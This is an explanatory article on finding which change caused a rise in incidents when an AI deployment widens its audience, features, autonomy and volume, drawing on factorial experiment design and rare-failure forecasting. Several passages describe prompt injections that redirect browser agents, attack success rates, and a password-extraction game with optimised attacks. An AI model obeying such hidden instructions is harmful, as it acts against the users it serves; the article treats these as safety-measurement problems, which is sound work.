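# Finding the Cause of Incidents When an AI Deployment Expands in Several Ways at Once

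## What happens to the evidence when several things change at once

Companies keep changing their AI systems after launch by opening them to new groups of users, adding features, letting them do more without asking first, and serving more requests. Sometimes incidents rise in the same weeks. An incident here is any event in live use that the developer would want to prevent, such as a private email reaching a stranger, a purchase nobody approved, or dangerous advice to a teenager. Attribution means finding out which change caused the rise. It is fairly easy when one thing has changed but can be impossible when several have changed together, even with complete logs.

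Deployments commonly expand along four axes. Audience is who may use the system. Features are what it can do, such as browse the web or make payments. Autonomy is how much it does before a person approves. Volume is how much people use it. Unlike the other three, volume is seldom set directly by developers, and it grows as they add users and features.

Claude in Chrome, a browser extension from the AI company Anthropic, lets the company's model Claude read the page a user has open, click links and fill in forms with the user's existing logins. Anthropic's 2026 announcement *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that the extension left its test phase on every paid plan and that Claude could now act in the browser without the user approving each step. The same release added a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) that checks each action against the user's request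 before the action runs. The first two changes might increase incidents, and the classifier should reduce them. If the number of incidents then stayed the same, that would be weak evidence that wider access was harmless, because the classifier might have offset an increase.

The steps were also smaller than the announcement alone suggests. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), the extension had been available in beta to subscribers on all paid plans since 18 December 2025. Since November 2025, Max subscribers had been able to approve a whole plan of work and let Claude carry it out without further questions. The only changes in audience were the removal of the beta label and the arrival of anyone who had been waiting for that. Anthropic gave no user figures.

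### Counting incidents

Exposure is the amount of use in which an incident could occur. Developers count it in sessions, requests, agent runs or, for driverless cars, miles. The incident rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure, so twenty incidents in 1 million sessions is the same rate as eighty in 4 million. The number of incidents matters to the people harmed and to the staff who deal with the harm, while the rate shows whether each use has become more dangerous.

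Whether the incident rate rises can depend on whether it is measured per user or per message. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* promised unlimited text chats to people on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans. If someone who used to stop at the limit now sends three times as many messages, and each message is as risky as before, incidents for that user will triple while incidents per message stay the same.

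A subtler case comes from Anthropic's tests of its browser agent against prompt injections, which are malicious instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or email to redirect the agent. Without extra safeguards, 17.6% of the attacks that reached Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, compared with 3.8% for the later Claude Opus 5. But fewer attacks reached Opus 4.5, because an agent's own actions sometimes keep it away from the malicious text. The gap between the two models is therefore narrower when measured as a share of all attacks launched.

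Confounding remains a problem even with a well-chosen rate. When two or more changes happen together, it is impossible to tell from the data which one produced the effect. OpenAI partly avoided this in August by staggering its release. Free and Go users got a new default model, GPT‑5.6 Luna, in the week of the announcement. Unlimited chats and a Think button, which gives the model more time on hard questions, followed a week later. Comparing the weeks might show something about the effect of Luna alone, but it can't separate the effects of the unlimited chats and the button.

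### An invented example

Suppose an assistant handles 1 million sessions a week, with 10 incidents. On the same day, its developer opens it to a new audience and adds a browsing feature. Sessions grow to 4 million a week and incidents to 80. For simplicity, suppose also that every later session comes from the new audience and has browsing switched on, and that the rates are exact, although chance matters a good deal with counts this small. The rate has doubled from 10 to 20 incidents per million sessions, so growth in use cannot explain the whole rise.

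The developer knows the incident rates before either change and after both. The new audience never used the system without browsing, and the old audience never used it with browsing. The table shows three ways to fill in the missing rates, in incidents per million sessions.

| What doubled the rate | Neither change (observed) | New audience, no browsing (never occurred) | Old audience, browsing (never occurred) | Both changes (observed) |
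|---|---|---|---|---|
| The audience | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Browsing | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Only the two together | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The observed columns are identical in every row, so the record fits all three explanations equally well, and each is plausible. The new users might be teenagers who ask for riskier things whatever tools the assistant has. Browsing might expose everybody to prompt injection. Or the old users might be software engineers who notice when the assistant has picked up something odd from a web page, while the new users don't, and without browsing there are no web pages to cause the problem. More weeks of the same traffic would make the estimate of 20 more precise but leave the middle columns empty, so they would not help tell the explanations apart.

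Real deployments often leave a little more evidence than this. Old users usually stay, and if they also get browsing, their sessions fill one of the empty columns, provided the log records which users are new.

The remedy depends on the cause. If the new audience doubled the rate, the developer should narrow access for the new users or give them stronger protections, and can leave browsing unchanged. If browsing doubled it, the developer needs to repair or withdraw the feature for everyone, including the old users, but can keep the new audience. If the increase required both the new audience and browsing, the new users can keep the assistant without browsing and the old users can have browsing.

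Switching browsing off may not identify the cause. If the audience was the cause, the rate stays at 20 and users have lost a feature with no reduction in incidents. If the rate drops to 10, the developer can rule out the audience as the sole cause, but the table shows the same drop whether the cause was browsing alone or browsing combined with the new audience. The developer therefore still does not know whether browsing is safe for the old users.

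In experimental design, a main effect is the average change in the outcome when one factor changes, taken over the settings of the others. In the table's top row, the new audience adds 10 incidents per million both with and without browsing, so its main effect is 10, and the main effect of browsing is zero. An interaction exists when the effect of one change depends on whether another has also happened. In the bottom row, the new audience adds nothing without browsing and 10 with it, so the interaction is the difference, 10 (some textbooks halve it). The main effect of the audience in that row is the average, 5, and the same calculation gives 5 for browsing. A reader who saw only the main effects would blame both changes equally and miss that the extra incidents appear only when both are made.

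In symbols, let *a* be what the new audience adds by itself, *f* what browsing adds by itself, and *i* whatever extra appears when both are present. The record then gives the developer one equation:

*a* + *f* + *i* = 10

One equation cannot determine three unknowns. Each row of the table is a solution in which one term accounts for the whole increase of 10, but there are infinitely many others. If *a* = 5, *f* = 5 and *i* = 0, each change causes half the increase. A more troublesome solution is *a* = 10, *f* = 10 and *i* = −10, where either change alone doubles the rate and the other adds nothing, so withdrawing only one of them would not lower the rate. Testing the two missing combinations in an experiment would give *a* and *f* directly and *i* by subtraction.

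### Adding effects or multiplying them

The rate is only part of the rise, because volume grew as well. Incidents went from 10 to 80, a rise of 70. At the old rate, the 3 million extra sessions would have produced 30 more incidents. At the old volume, the higher rate would have produced 10 more. That makes 40. The remaining 30 need both, since they come from the extra sessions at the extra rate:

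70 = (3 × 10) + (1 × 10) + (3 × 10)

The joint 30 can be assigned to either volume or the rate, and the choice is an accounting convention. Growth accounts for 60 of the 70 (86%) if the joint 30 is assigned to volume, but only 30 of the 70 (43%) if it is assigned to the rate. A company could therefore attribute the rise mostly to popularity, and a critic could attribute it mostly to a decline in safety, both with correct arithmetic.

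The joint term disappears if the effects are multiplied. Sessions grew fourfold and the rate grew twofold, so incidents grew eightfold. On this scale, the growth can also be divided between the two causes by counting doublings. Volume doubled twice and the rate doubled once, so volume accounts for two thirds of the growth. An interaction is a departure from the rule chosen for combining effects, so a different rule can make it appear or disappear.

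This holds for the audience and browsing too. Suppose the missing columns had both been 15. If the effects add, each change contributes 5, and 10 + 5 + 5 gives the observed 20, so there is no interaction. If they multiply, each change raises the rate by half, and 10 × 1.5 × 1.5 gives 22.5. The observed 20 is lower, so there is a negative interaction, meaning the changes together do less harm than their separate effects would imply. The choice of scale makes no difference to the table's three rows. The top two show no interaction on either scale, and the bottom one shows it on both.

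Multiplication suits sessions and rate because the number of incidents is their product. The additive count is usually more useful for choosing a remedy, since harm arrives in whole incidents, but the incidents that different remedies prevent can overlap. Bringing the rate back to 10 at the present volume would prevent 40 incidents a week, and cutting volume back to 1 million sessions at the present rate would prevent 60. These add up to 100, more than the 80 incidents that occur, because each figure includes the same joint 30.

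### What to withdraw and what to widen

Some decisions don't require knowing the cause. If the invented developer plans to double sessions again with the same users and features, all three explanations lead to a forecast of 160 incidents a week, as long as growth itself doesn't change the rate. The cause matters when the next step changes the mix of users or features. Offering browsing to a group like the old audience would lead to 10 incidents per million if the new audience caused the rise or if the rise took both changes, and 20 if browsing alone caused it.

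OpenAI's dots show how soon that next step can come. Dots are always-on agents in ChatGPT that work on a user's goals between conversations. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) date their launch to 29 September, for eligible adults on the Pro and Business Premium plans, except Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. For the first month, using a dot did not count against a plan's allowance, which encourages heavier use. On 28 October, Pro users in the United States began to get a way to text their dots. The November notes add two features for users in the United States: Wallet, which lets a dot make purchases the user has approved, and suggestions based on the user's health records.

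On 2 December OpenAI extended the agents to the Plus plan worldwide and to the European countries that had been waiting (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). It also described a change in autonomy: a dot had become "less likely to ask for permission you've already given" (quoted in PYMNTS, *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users*, 2026). OpenAI said only that this change had happened some time since September.

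Suppose, hypothetically, that incidents per task among American Pro users had doubled in November. If Wallet alone was the cause, OpenAI could open dots to Europe without Wallet and expect the old rate there. If the cause was that dots asked less often, the problem would affect every new user on every plan, and OpenAI would need to restore the questions before expanding anything. If the increase required both changes, Europe would look safe until Wallet launched there.

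## One change at a time or all combinations: what the theory of experiments says

The invented developer could not separate the effect of the new audience from that of browsing because two of the four combinations never occurred. Experimental design is the branch of statistics that deals with which combinations to run, and much of it began in farm trials. In the 1920s Ronald Fisher worked at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England. Experimenters often said they should ask nature a single question at a time. Fisher (1926), in *The arrangement of field experiments*, called this view wholly mistaken. He wrote that nature would respond best to "a logical and carefully thought out questionnaire", and would often refuse to answer a single question until the experimenter had raised another topic. For instance, the effect of a fertiliser on a crop may depend on what else is in the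 soil.

An experiment that runs every combination of its factors has a factorial design. Engineers at the bearing manufacturer SKF once wanted to know whether a cheaper cage (the part that holds the balls apart) would shorten a bearing's life. They planned four runs with the standard cage and four with the cheaper one. Christer Hellstrand, the statistician they consulted, showed them that the same eight runs could also test a heat treatment and a change to the osculation, which is how closely the groove in the ring fits the ball. The cage turned out to matter little. Averaged over the two cages, the relative lifetimes were these:

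| | Standard osculation | Modified osculation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard heat treatment | 18 | 23 |
| Modified heat treatment | 21 | 106 |

Heat treatment alone added 3 to the bearings' life and osculation alone added 5, so an engineer who had tested each separately would have expected a life of about 26 with both changes. The bearings actually lasted 106. This was good for SKF, but if the numbers were incident rates, a developer would want to find such an effect before launch.

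Frank Yates, Fisher's colleague at Rothamsted, devised a quick way to calculate every effect from such results. The method starts with the results in the order neither, heat, osculation, both, which here are 18, 21, 23 and 106. Adding the two numbers in each pair, then subtracting the first from the second in each pair, gives 39, 129, 3 and 83. Repeating the procedure on the new list gives 168, 86, 90 and 80. The last number, 80, is the interaction. Halving 86 and 90 gives the main effects of heat treatment (43) and osculation (45).

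### Eight combinations and eight runs

Let the invented developer make a third change and allow the assistant to act without approval. Three changes that are each on or off make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Keep *a* (audience) and *f* (browsing) from the earlier equation, and write *r* for the incident rate before any change and *u* for what unapproved action adds alone. The earlier *i* becomes *af*, and the other two pairs are *au* and *fu* (each is one quantity, not a product). Anything still unexplained when all three are present is *afu*. The rate with everything switched on is then

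*r* + *a* + *f* + *u* + *af* + *au* + *fu* + *afu*

The full factorial observes eight rates and so determines all eight unknowns.

The factorial design also uses its runs efficiently. Each run is a week of traffic of fixed size in one combination, and σ is the standard deviation of the measured rate, or the typical size of the chance error. Four of the eight runs have browsing and four do not, and the main effect of browsing is the difference between the two averages. An average of four runs has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of σ²/4. Variances add when one average is subtracted from the other, so the estimated main effect has a variance of σ²/2.

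A developer who tests one change at a time uses four combinations: the unchanged system and each change alone. With *m* runs of each, the estimated effect of browsing has variance 2σ²/*m*. Matching the factorial's variance of σ²/2 takes *m* = 4, or 16 runs in all. (Running the unchanged system six times and each change three times reduces the total to 15, because 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2.) The factorial needs fewer runs because all eight contribute to the estimate for every change, whereas a run with browsing alone doesn't help estimate the effects of the audience or unapproved action. For *k* changes, with equal numbers of runs per combination, one-at-a-time testing needs (*k* + 1)/2 times as many runs as the factorial.

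The comparison is fair only if there are no interactions, since otherwise the plans estimate different things. One-at-a-time testing gives *f*, the effect of browsing on the system as it was. The factorial's main effect is an average over all the settings of the other two changes:

*f* + *af*/2 + *fu*/2 + *afu*/4

A developer who wants to estimate *f* itself without assuming that the interactions are zero can use only two of the factorial's eight runs. The variance of that estimate is 2σ², four times that of the main effect's estimate.

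### What common expansion plans can identify

Companies rarely run all eight combinations. The table shows which ones occur under four simpler plans. In the stepwise plan, the company widens the audience first, then adds browsing, then lets the AI act without approval.

| Audience | Browsing | Unapproved action | All at once | Stepwise | One at a time | Half fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
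| Old | Off | Off | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| New | Off | Off | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Old | On | Off | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Old | Off | On | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| New | On | Off | – | Yes | – | – |
| New | Off | On | – | – | – | – |
| Old | On | On | – | – | – | – |
| New | On | On | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |

If a developer makes all three changes at once, it has two incident rates, one from before the changes and one from after. The difference between them is the sum of three single effects, three two-way interactions and one three-way interaction, which gives one equation with seven unknowns. With two changes, there were three unknowns.

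The stepwise plan yields three differences:

- Widening the audience: *a*
- Adding browsing: *f* + *af*
- Allowing unapproved action: *u* + *au* + *fu* + *afu*

Each interaction shows up in the step that adds the last of its members. If the only real effect is an interaction of 10 between the new audience and browsing, and browsing is added second, the rate jumps at that step and browsing appears to be the cause. Had the developer added browsing first, the rate would have jumped when the new users arrived, even though the final system would be identical. OpenAI's dots followed roughly this pattern, with Wallet arriving in November and the Plus plan in December, so an interaction between purchases and Plus subscribers would have appeared as a December rise.

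A stepwise record still supports one decision, undoing the latest step, because that returns the system to a combination whose incident rate the developer has already observed. Undoing the audience step while keeping the other two would leave the original users with browsing and the ability to act without approval, a combination nobody has tried. Even for the latest step, the earlier rate is a reliable guide only if nothing else has changed since, and a new kind of attack could have arrived in the same week as the step.

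Testing each change alone, and withdrawing it before trying the next, gives clean values for *a*, *f* and *u* but no information about interactions. A cautious developer might therefore test each change alone and then all three together, which takes four runs instead of eight. Statisticians call this a half fraction of the full design. To estimate the main effect of the audience, the developer averages the two runs with new users and subtracts the average of the two runs without them. The resulting figure equals the true main effect of the audience plus half the interaction between browsing and unapproved action.

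That second term can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose the rate rises from 10 to 20 only when the assistant can both browse and act without approval, and the audience makes no difference. The three single-change runs each give 10, and the run with all three changes gives 20. The estimate for the audience is (10 + 20)/2 − (10 + 10)/2 = 5, and the estimates for browsing and unapproved action are also 5. The developer would restrict the new users with no benefit. The opposite half fraction consists of the unchanged system and the three pairs. It gives (10 + 10)/2 − (10 + 20)/2 = −5 for the audience, so new users would appear to make the system safer. The developer gets the correct answer of zero only by running both halves, which together make up the full factorial.

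Two effects are aliased when the combinations that would separate them are missing, as they are here. If the developer also has the rate of the unchanged system, and it has not drifted, the rates are 10 for the unchanged system, 10 for each of the three changes alone, and 20 for all three together. Each change alone looks harmless, so the rise must come from an interaction, but the developer still can't tell which pair caused it or whether it took all three changes.

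### Resolution and sparsity

Designers grade fractions by resolution, written in Roman numerals. In a resolution III design, the main effects are separate from one another but aliased with two-way interactions, as in the half fraction just described. Resolution IV also separates main effects from two-way interactions, but some two-way interactions remain aliased with one another. Resolution V separates those as well. A half fraction's resolution rises with the number of changes. Four changes take eight runs and give resolution IV, and five take sixteen runs and give resolution V.

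Running only a fraction of the combinations makes sense if most of the missing effects are negligible. Experimenters defend this with the sparsity-of-effects principle, which holds that main effects and two-way interactions dominate most systems and that higher interactions are rare. The principle also helps them interpret aliased effects, which the fraction cannot separate. In a textbook experiment on the filtration rate of a chemical process, an eight-run half fraction of four factors gave estimates of 19 for temperature, 14 for formaldehyde concentration, 16.5 for stirring rate and 1.5 for pressure. It also gave −18.5 for two aliased interactions, temperature with concentration and pressure with stirring. The eight runs alone could not show which was responsible. Since pressure seemed to do almost nothing, temperature with concentration was the natural reading, and the full sixteen-run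 experiment supported it.

In *A role for "one-factor-at-a-time" experimentation in parameter design*, Frey, Engelhardt and Greitzer (2003) collected 27 published full factorial experiments from engineering and science, covering 66 measured outcomes such as surface roughness and lamp life. Interactions accounted for more than a quarter of the variation between combinations for 31 of the 66 outcomes, and more than half for 21.

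Those figures are probably too high. Frey and colleagues counted all variation that the main effects did not explain as interaction, and they acknowledge that this may overstate it. An experiment with four on/off factors has four main effects and eleven interactions, so pure noise would on average put 11/15 of the variation, or 73%, into the interactions. Some outcomes that interactions seem to dominate may therefore be mostly noise. Even so, the sample gives little reason to assume that interactions are negligible, and there is a further reason to doubt that assumption for AI agents. Prompt injection does the most harm when an agent can both read hostile text and act on it, which is an interaction almost by definition.

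### Why interactions are expensive to measure

Running every combination makes an interaction identifiable, but the estimate may still be too noisy to use. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2018) calculated the sample size needed in a balanced two-by-two test. In our case, half of the *N* users in such a test would come from each audience, and half of each audience would get browsing. Here σ is the standard deviation of the outcome across users.

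The main effect of browsing is the difference between two averages, each over *N*/2 users. Its standard error, the typical amount by which chance moves the estimate, is

√(σ²/(*N*/2) + σ²/(*N*/2)) = 2σ/√*N*

The interaction is a difference between differences: the effect of browsing on new users minus its effect on old users. It involves four averages, each over *N*/4 users, so its standard error is

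√(4 × σ²/(*N*/4)) = 4σ/√*N*

The standard error of the interaction estimate is twice that of the main effect. If the interaction is also half the size of the main effect, as Gelman assumes, its signal-to-noise ratio is a quarter as large. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so matching the main effect's ratio takes 4² = 16 times as many users.

Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a real effect. A test with 80% power for the main effect has only 10% power for an interaction half as large, so a developer who relies on it will usually miss the interaction. Estimates of the interaction that do reach statistical significance are, on average, more than three times the true size, because only estimates inflated by chance are large enough to be significant.

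The multiplier depends heavily on the size of the interaction, as Gelman explains in a follow-up of the same name (2023). In each row below, browsing has an average effect of 20 in whatever units the developer uses.

| Effect on old users | Effect on new users | Interaction | Users needed, relative to the main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | 10 | 16 times |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 4 times |
| 0 | 40 | 40 | The same number |

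The bottom row shows the same pattern as the invented case in which browsing harms only new users. In that case, a test large enough to find the main effect can also find the interaction. Gelman would have little interest in the average there and would report the effect on each group. The factor of 16 applies when browsing harms everyone but harms new users somewhat more. The developer then has to repair browsing for both audiences, so an imprecise estimate of the interaction usually does less harm.

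Developers can't assign users to an audience. Gelman's tables suit this situation, since he had in mind a group that people already belong to and a treatment that the experimenter assigns. Developers assign browsing at random, so comparing its effect in the two groups is sound, but the comparison doesn't show why browsing is riskier for the new users.

A table in *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials*, an article on medical trials, illustrates the same rule with sample sizes. With a main effect of 0.3 standard deviations, a trial needs 664 people in total to detect an interaction of 0.6, but 10,624 to detect one of 0.15. Incidents in live use are much rarer than the outcomes these calculations assume, so the samples needed are even larger.

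Some teaching material claims the opposite, that interactions and main effects have equal power. A blog post, *Most multifactor interventions have interactions* (2020), traces this myth to a correct statement. If an analyst codes each factor as −1 or +1, all the regression coefficients have the same standard error, so coefficients of equal size have equal power. But that coding divides a main effect by 2 and an interaction by 4. Equal coefficients therefore mean that the interaction is twice as large as the main effect, which is the case in the bottom row of the table.

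A common way to avoid needing a larger sample is to test each group separately. An analyst finds that browsing raised incidents significantly among new users, finds no significant rise among old users, and concludes that the effect differs between them. But the effect could be the same in both groups and be significant in only one by chance. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, lists this mistake among the reasons why so many small studies appear to find interactions. A sound test compares the two effects directly, which takes many more people. In the blog's example, if a first study of one effect had 100 subjects, a second study testing whether some condition reduces that effect by 70% needs 800.

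### Leaving interactions out of the analysis

Even when an experiment runs all the combinations, leaving the interactions out of the calculation because they are hard to measure can change which results are statistically significant. *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments* (Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich, 2025) reviews 27 factorial experiments published in the five leading economics journals between 2007 and 2017. Nineteen of them used the short model, which has a term for each treatment but none for the interactions. When the three economists added the interactions, more than half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

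In a balanced test of audience and browsing, the short model estimates *f* + *af*/2. If the interaction is zero, this equals *f*, and the estimate has half the variance. In the invented case where only the two changes together do harm, the short model estimates the main effect of 5 calculated earlier. With enough data, that effect will be significant even though browsing has no effect on old users.

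Losing significance does not make the original results false. The full model has larger standard errors for the single effects, 0.89 against 0.63 for the averaged main effects in Gelman's simulation of 1,000 observations, and some of the economists' results would have lost significance for that reason alone. The short model's figure is also a legitimate average, provided the reader knows that it assumes half the users are new, but a company that is about to let everyone in needs *f* + *af*.

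### When changing one thing at a time wins

One-at-a-time testing has had defenders. The economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage argued in 1947 that it suits a search for the best settings. The statistician Cuthbert Daniel suggested in 1973 using it only for effects at least four times the standard deviation of the chance error. Frey and colleagues simulated experiments on the 66 outcomes to test when it does better than testing a fraction of all combinations.

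They studied an adaptive version, in which the experimenter changes one factor, keeps the change if the result improves, reverses it if not, and moves on to the next factor. They compared this with resolution III fractions that use the same number of runs, simulating each plan 1,000 times at each of eleven levels of added noise. They scored each plan by the share of the possible improvement it achieved, averaged over the outcomes in each group.

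| Share of variation from interactions | No noise: one at a time | No noise: fraction | Noise as large as the effects: one at a time | Noise as large as the effects: fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 100% | 99% | 69% | 75% |
| 10–25% | 96% | 90% | 64% | 70% |
| 25–50% | 86% | 67% | 56% | 50% |
| Over 50% | 80% | 39% | 59% | 35% |

Adaptive one-at-a-time testing tended to do better when the noise was less than a quarter of the size of the effects, or when interactions accounted for more than a quarter of the variation. The second result is surprising because the method cannot measure interactions. Frey and colleagues suggest that the adaptive plan may benefit from interactions without measuring them, and that experimenters using the fractional design may mistake interactions for main effects. SKF's bearings illustrate the first possibility. Starting from 18, an engineer who tried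 the new osculation would get 23 and keep it, then add the heat treatment and get 106. An engineer who went back to the standard bearing before each test would get only 23 and 21.

This supports using the method to find good settings when only a few runs are possible, and none of the experiments had more than six factors. Frey and colleagues acknowledge that the knowledge gained from an experiment can matter as much as the improvement. A developer who only wants a safer assistant could follow the adaptive plan, keeping a change if incidents stay level and reversing it if they rise. In a stepwise expansion, by contrast, the company usually keeps each change whatever happens. But the adaptive plan doesn't explain why a reversed change did harm, which the developer needs to know before offering that change to a different group.

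Noise is the other obstacle. If incidents occur independently, a weekly count that averages ten has a standard deviation of about 3.2, so a doubling to 20 is an increase of only about three standard deviations and fails Daniel's test. Over four weeks, the same doubling would add 40 incidents against a standard deviation of about 6.3, which would pass. Laboratory tests fit his rule better than live traffic does because a developer can easily repeat them.

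### Putting people in the riskiest combination

A field trial can grow every combination on some plot without hurting anyone, but a factorial test of a live AI system deliberately gives some users the riskiest combination. With three changes and equal groups, an eighth of the participants get all three and half get at least two. In the bearing table, the two modifications together had about ten times the effect that their separate effects would suggest. If changes to an AI system combined that way to cause harm, the people harmed would be in these groups.

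Whether this objection holds depends on what the company would do without the test. If it has already decided to launch all three changes to everybody, testing them first exposes fewer people initially and provides a comparison. This defence fails if the company might never have launched the combination, or if a single incident could do irreversible harm.

Shrinking the group that gets the risky combination exposes fewer people to it, but the test then needs more participants overall to stay as precise. In a two-by-two test, the variance of the estimated interaction is the sum of σ²/*n* over the four groups, where *n* is the number of people in each. A balanced test with 40,000 people puts 10,000 in the risky group. If the developer puts only 2% of participants there and splits the rest evenly, the same precision takes about 148,000 people, of whom about 3,000 face the risky combination.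 The risky group needs at least 2,500 people to match that precision, however large the other three groups are. This calculation assumes equal variance in every group, but incident counts vary more where incidents are more common, so the true minimum is probably higher.

The developer could instead leave out the riskiest combination. In a two-by-two test, the remaining three groups still give sound estimates of what each change does alone, but forecasting the result of both together requires assuming that the effects add, which gave a forecast of 26 for the bearings. With three changes, the developer can run the other seven combinations, assume that the three-way interaction is zero, and calculate the eighth rate by adding the rates for the three pairs, subtracting the rates for the three single changes, and adding the original rate. This assumption is weaker than ruling out all interactions,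 and the principle of sparsity offers some support for it. But the forecast combines seven noisy measurements, so its variance is seven times that of a single run. Three-sevenths of participants in this smaller test would still get at least two of the changes, compared with half in the full factorial.

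## Growth in volume and rare incidents

Audience, features and autonomy can vary between sessions, but volume is a property of the whole deployment. A developer can switch browsing off for half its users but can't vary volume in the same way, so volume doesn't fit into a factorial test. Growth also brings more incidents even if the incident rate stays constant. Some of these will be failures so rare that nobody had seen them before, and they are easy to blame on whatever launched that month.

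### The first incident of a kind

Let *p* be the probability that one session produces a particular kind of failure, and suppose that sessions are independent. A single session passes without the failure with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* sessions all do so with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability of at least one incident is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For small *p*, this probability is very close to 1 − e^(−*np*), where *np* is the expected number of incidents. For example, a failure might happen once in 5 million sessions, regardless of who the user is or which features are on.

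| Sessions so far | Expected incidents | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.2 | 18% |
| 4 million | 0.8 | 55% |
| 10 million | 2 | 86% |
| 15 million | 3 | 95% |

The invented developer had 1 million sessions a week before its expansion and 4 million after. The increase raised its chance of seeing this failure in a three-week period from 45% to 91%. Staff who recall that the failure never happened before browsing launched may well be right, even though browsing did not cause it.

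The same formula applies to tests before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI describe forecasting an unreleased model's misbehaviour by having it write the next reply in recent ChatGPT conversations and counting the bad replies. They warn that a simulation of 1 million conversations is unlikely to include a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. By the formula, the chance of including one is just under 10%.

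### What zero incidents can show

After *n* sessions without an incident, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the incident rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The limit comes from setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the probability of no incidents in *n* sessions at rate *p*, equal to 0.05, which gives *np* ≈ 3. Any higher rate would have produced at least one incident with a probability of more than 95%. Ten weeks without an incident at 1 million sessions per week put the limit at 0.3 incidents per million sessions. If the true rate were at that limit, the first week at 4 million sessions would bring 1.2 incidents on average and at least one with a probability of 70%.

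Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly a trial looked for harm, how many patients it followed, and for how long. Thoroughness matters just as much for AI systems. If a developer's staff check 1% of those 10 million sessions, and nobody would hear of an incident any other way, *n* is 100,000 and the limit is 30 per million, a hundred times higher.

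A more direct calculation compares the number of sessions before and after the expansion. Suppose the ten clean weeks are followed by a single incident in the first week at the new volume. Of the 14 million sessions, 4 million came after the expansion, so at a constant rate per session the incident had a 4/14, or 29%, chance of falling in that week. A single incident is therefore no reason to suspect the expansion. Two incidents would both fall in that week 8% of the time, and three would all do so 2% of the time. Three would be hard to put down to volume alone, but they still wouldn't show which of the other changes was responsible.

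Developers also watch for many kinds of failure at once. If twenty kinds have each happened exactly once in those eleven weeks, we would expect about six of them to first appear in the week of the expansion, even if their rates had not changed.

### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

The formula needs a value for *p*, and a test without failures gives only an upper limit. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, gets more information from the same test by measuring how close each prompt came to causing a failure. It estimates each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the prompt produces the harmful behaviour. A prompt that the model refuses almost every time may still produce that behaviour once in 10,000 tries.

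The forecast focuses on the few worst prompts because most of the danger usually lies in them. The researchers convert each elicitation probability *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*. They take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect a nearly straight line at this end of the distribution. They fit the line and extend it to a share of 1/*n* to estimate the highest score among *n* prompts.

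On such a line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln *p* by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 succeeds 0.01% of the time and the riskiest in 1,000 succeeds 0.1% of the time. Then −ln *p* has gone from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Two more factors of 0.75 give a forecast of about 2% for the riskiest prompt in 100,000. The probability of at least one failure in a deployment follows from a more general version of the earlier formula, in which each prompt has its own probability:

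1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

This can be high even if no single prompt is likely to succeed.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. When they used a test of 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For the riskiest prompt across a wider range of test sizes, 72% were. Those forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some must have been very far off, although nearly all the probabilities were tiny. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

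Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the riskiest prompt would succeed more than half the time.

The forecast assumes that the deployment draws its prompts from the same source as the test and that only volume grows. In principle, the hypothetical developer could forecast the incidents that the old users would have produced at the new volume, and attribute any excess to the new audience or to browsing. In practice, such forecasts are often wrong by a factor of ten, so they cannot detect a doubling of incidents caused by those changes.

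Later tests also found bias in the forecasts. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to eleven open models, using real user prompts that the WildChat dataset marks as toxic. They scored each prompt by the probability that the reply would open with an offensive word. For every model, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the true probability for the riskiest prompt was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. These forecasts came from only 44 prompts, fewer than half as many as in the smallest test by Jones and colleagues, and an offensive first word is a crude measure of harm. With 5,000 test prompts, the average forecast was too high for four of the five scores they examined, among them reply length and toxicity.

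Forecasts can be too low when a kind of prompt is rare enough to be missing from the test but common enough to turn up in deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum demonstrated this with a game in which users try to make a model reveal a password and 0.32% of the prompts are specially optimised attacks. If prompts are independent, a test of 44 has a 13% chance of containing such an attack, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance. When the test contains none, the line describes only the ordinary prompts. When the researchers drew the test entirely from the mildest family of prompts and the deployment from the other families, the squared error of the forecast more than quadrupled. A new audience may also make a developer's forecast less accurate by bringing kinds of prompts that the old users never wrote.

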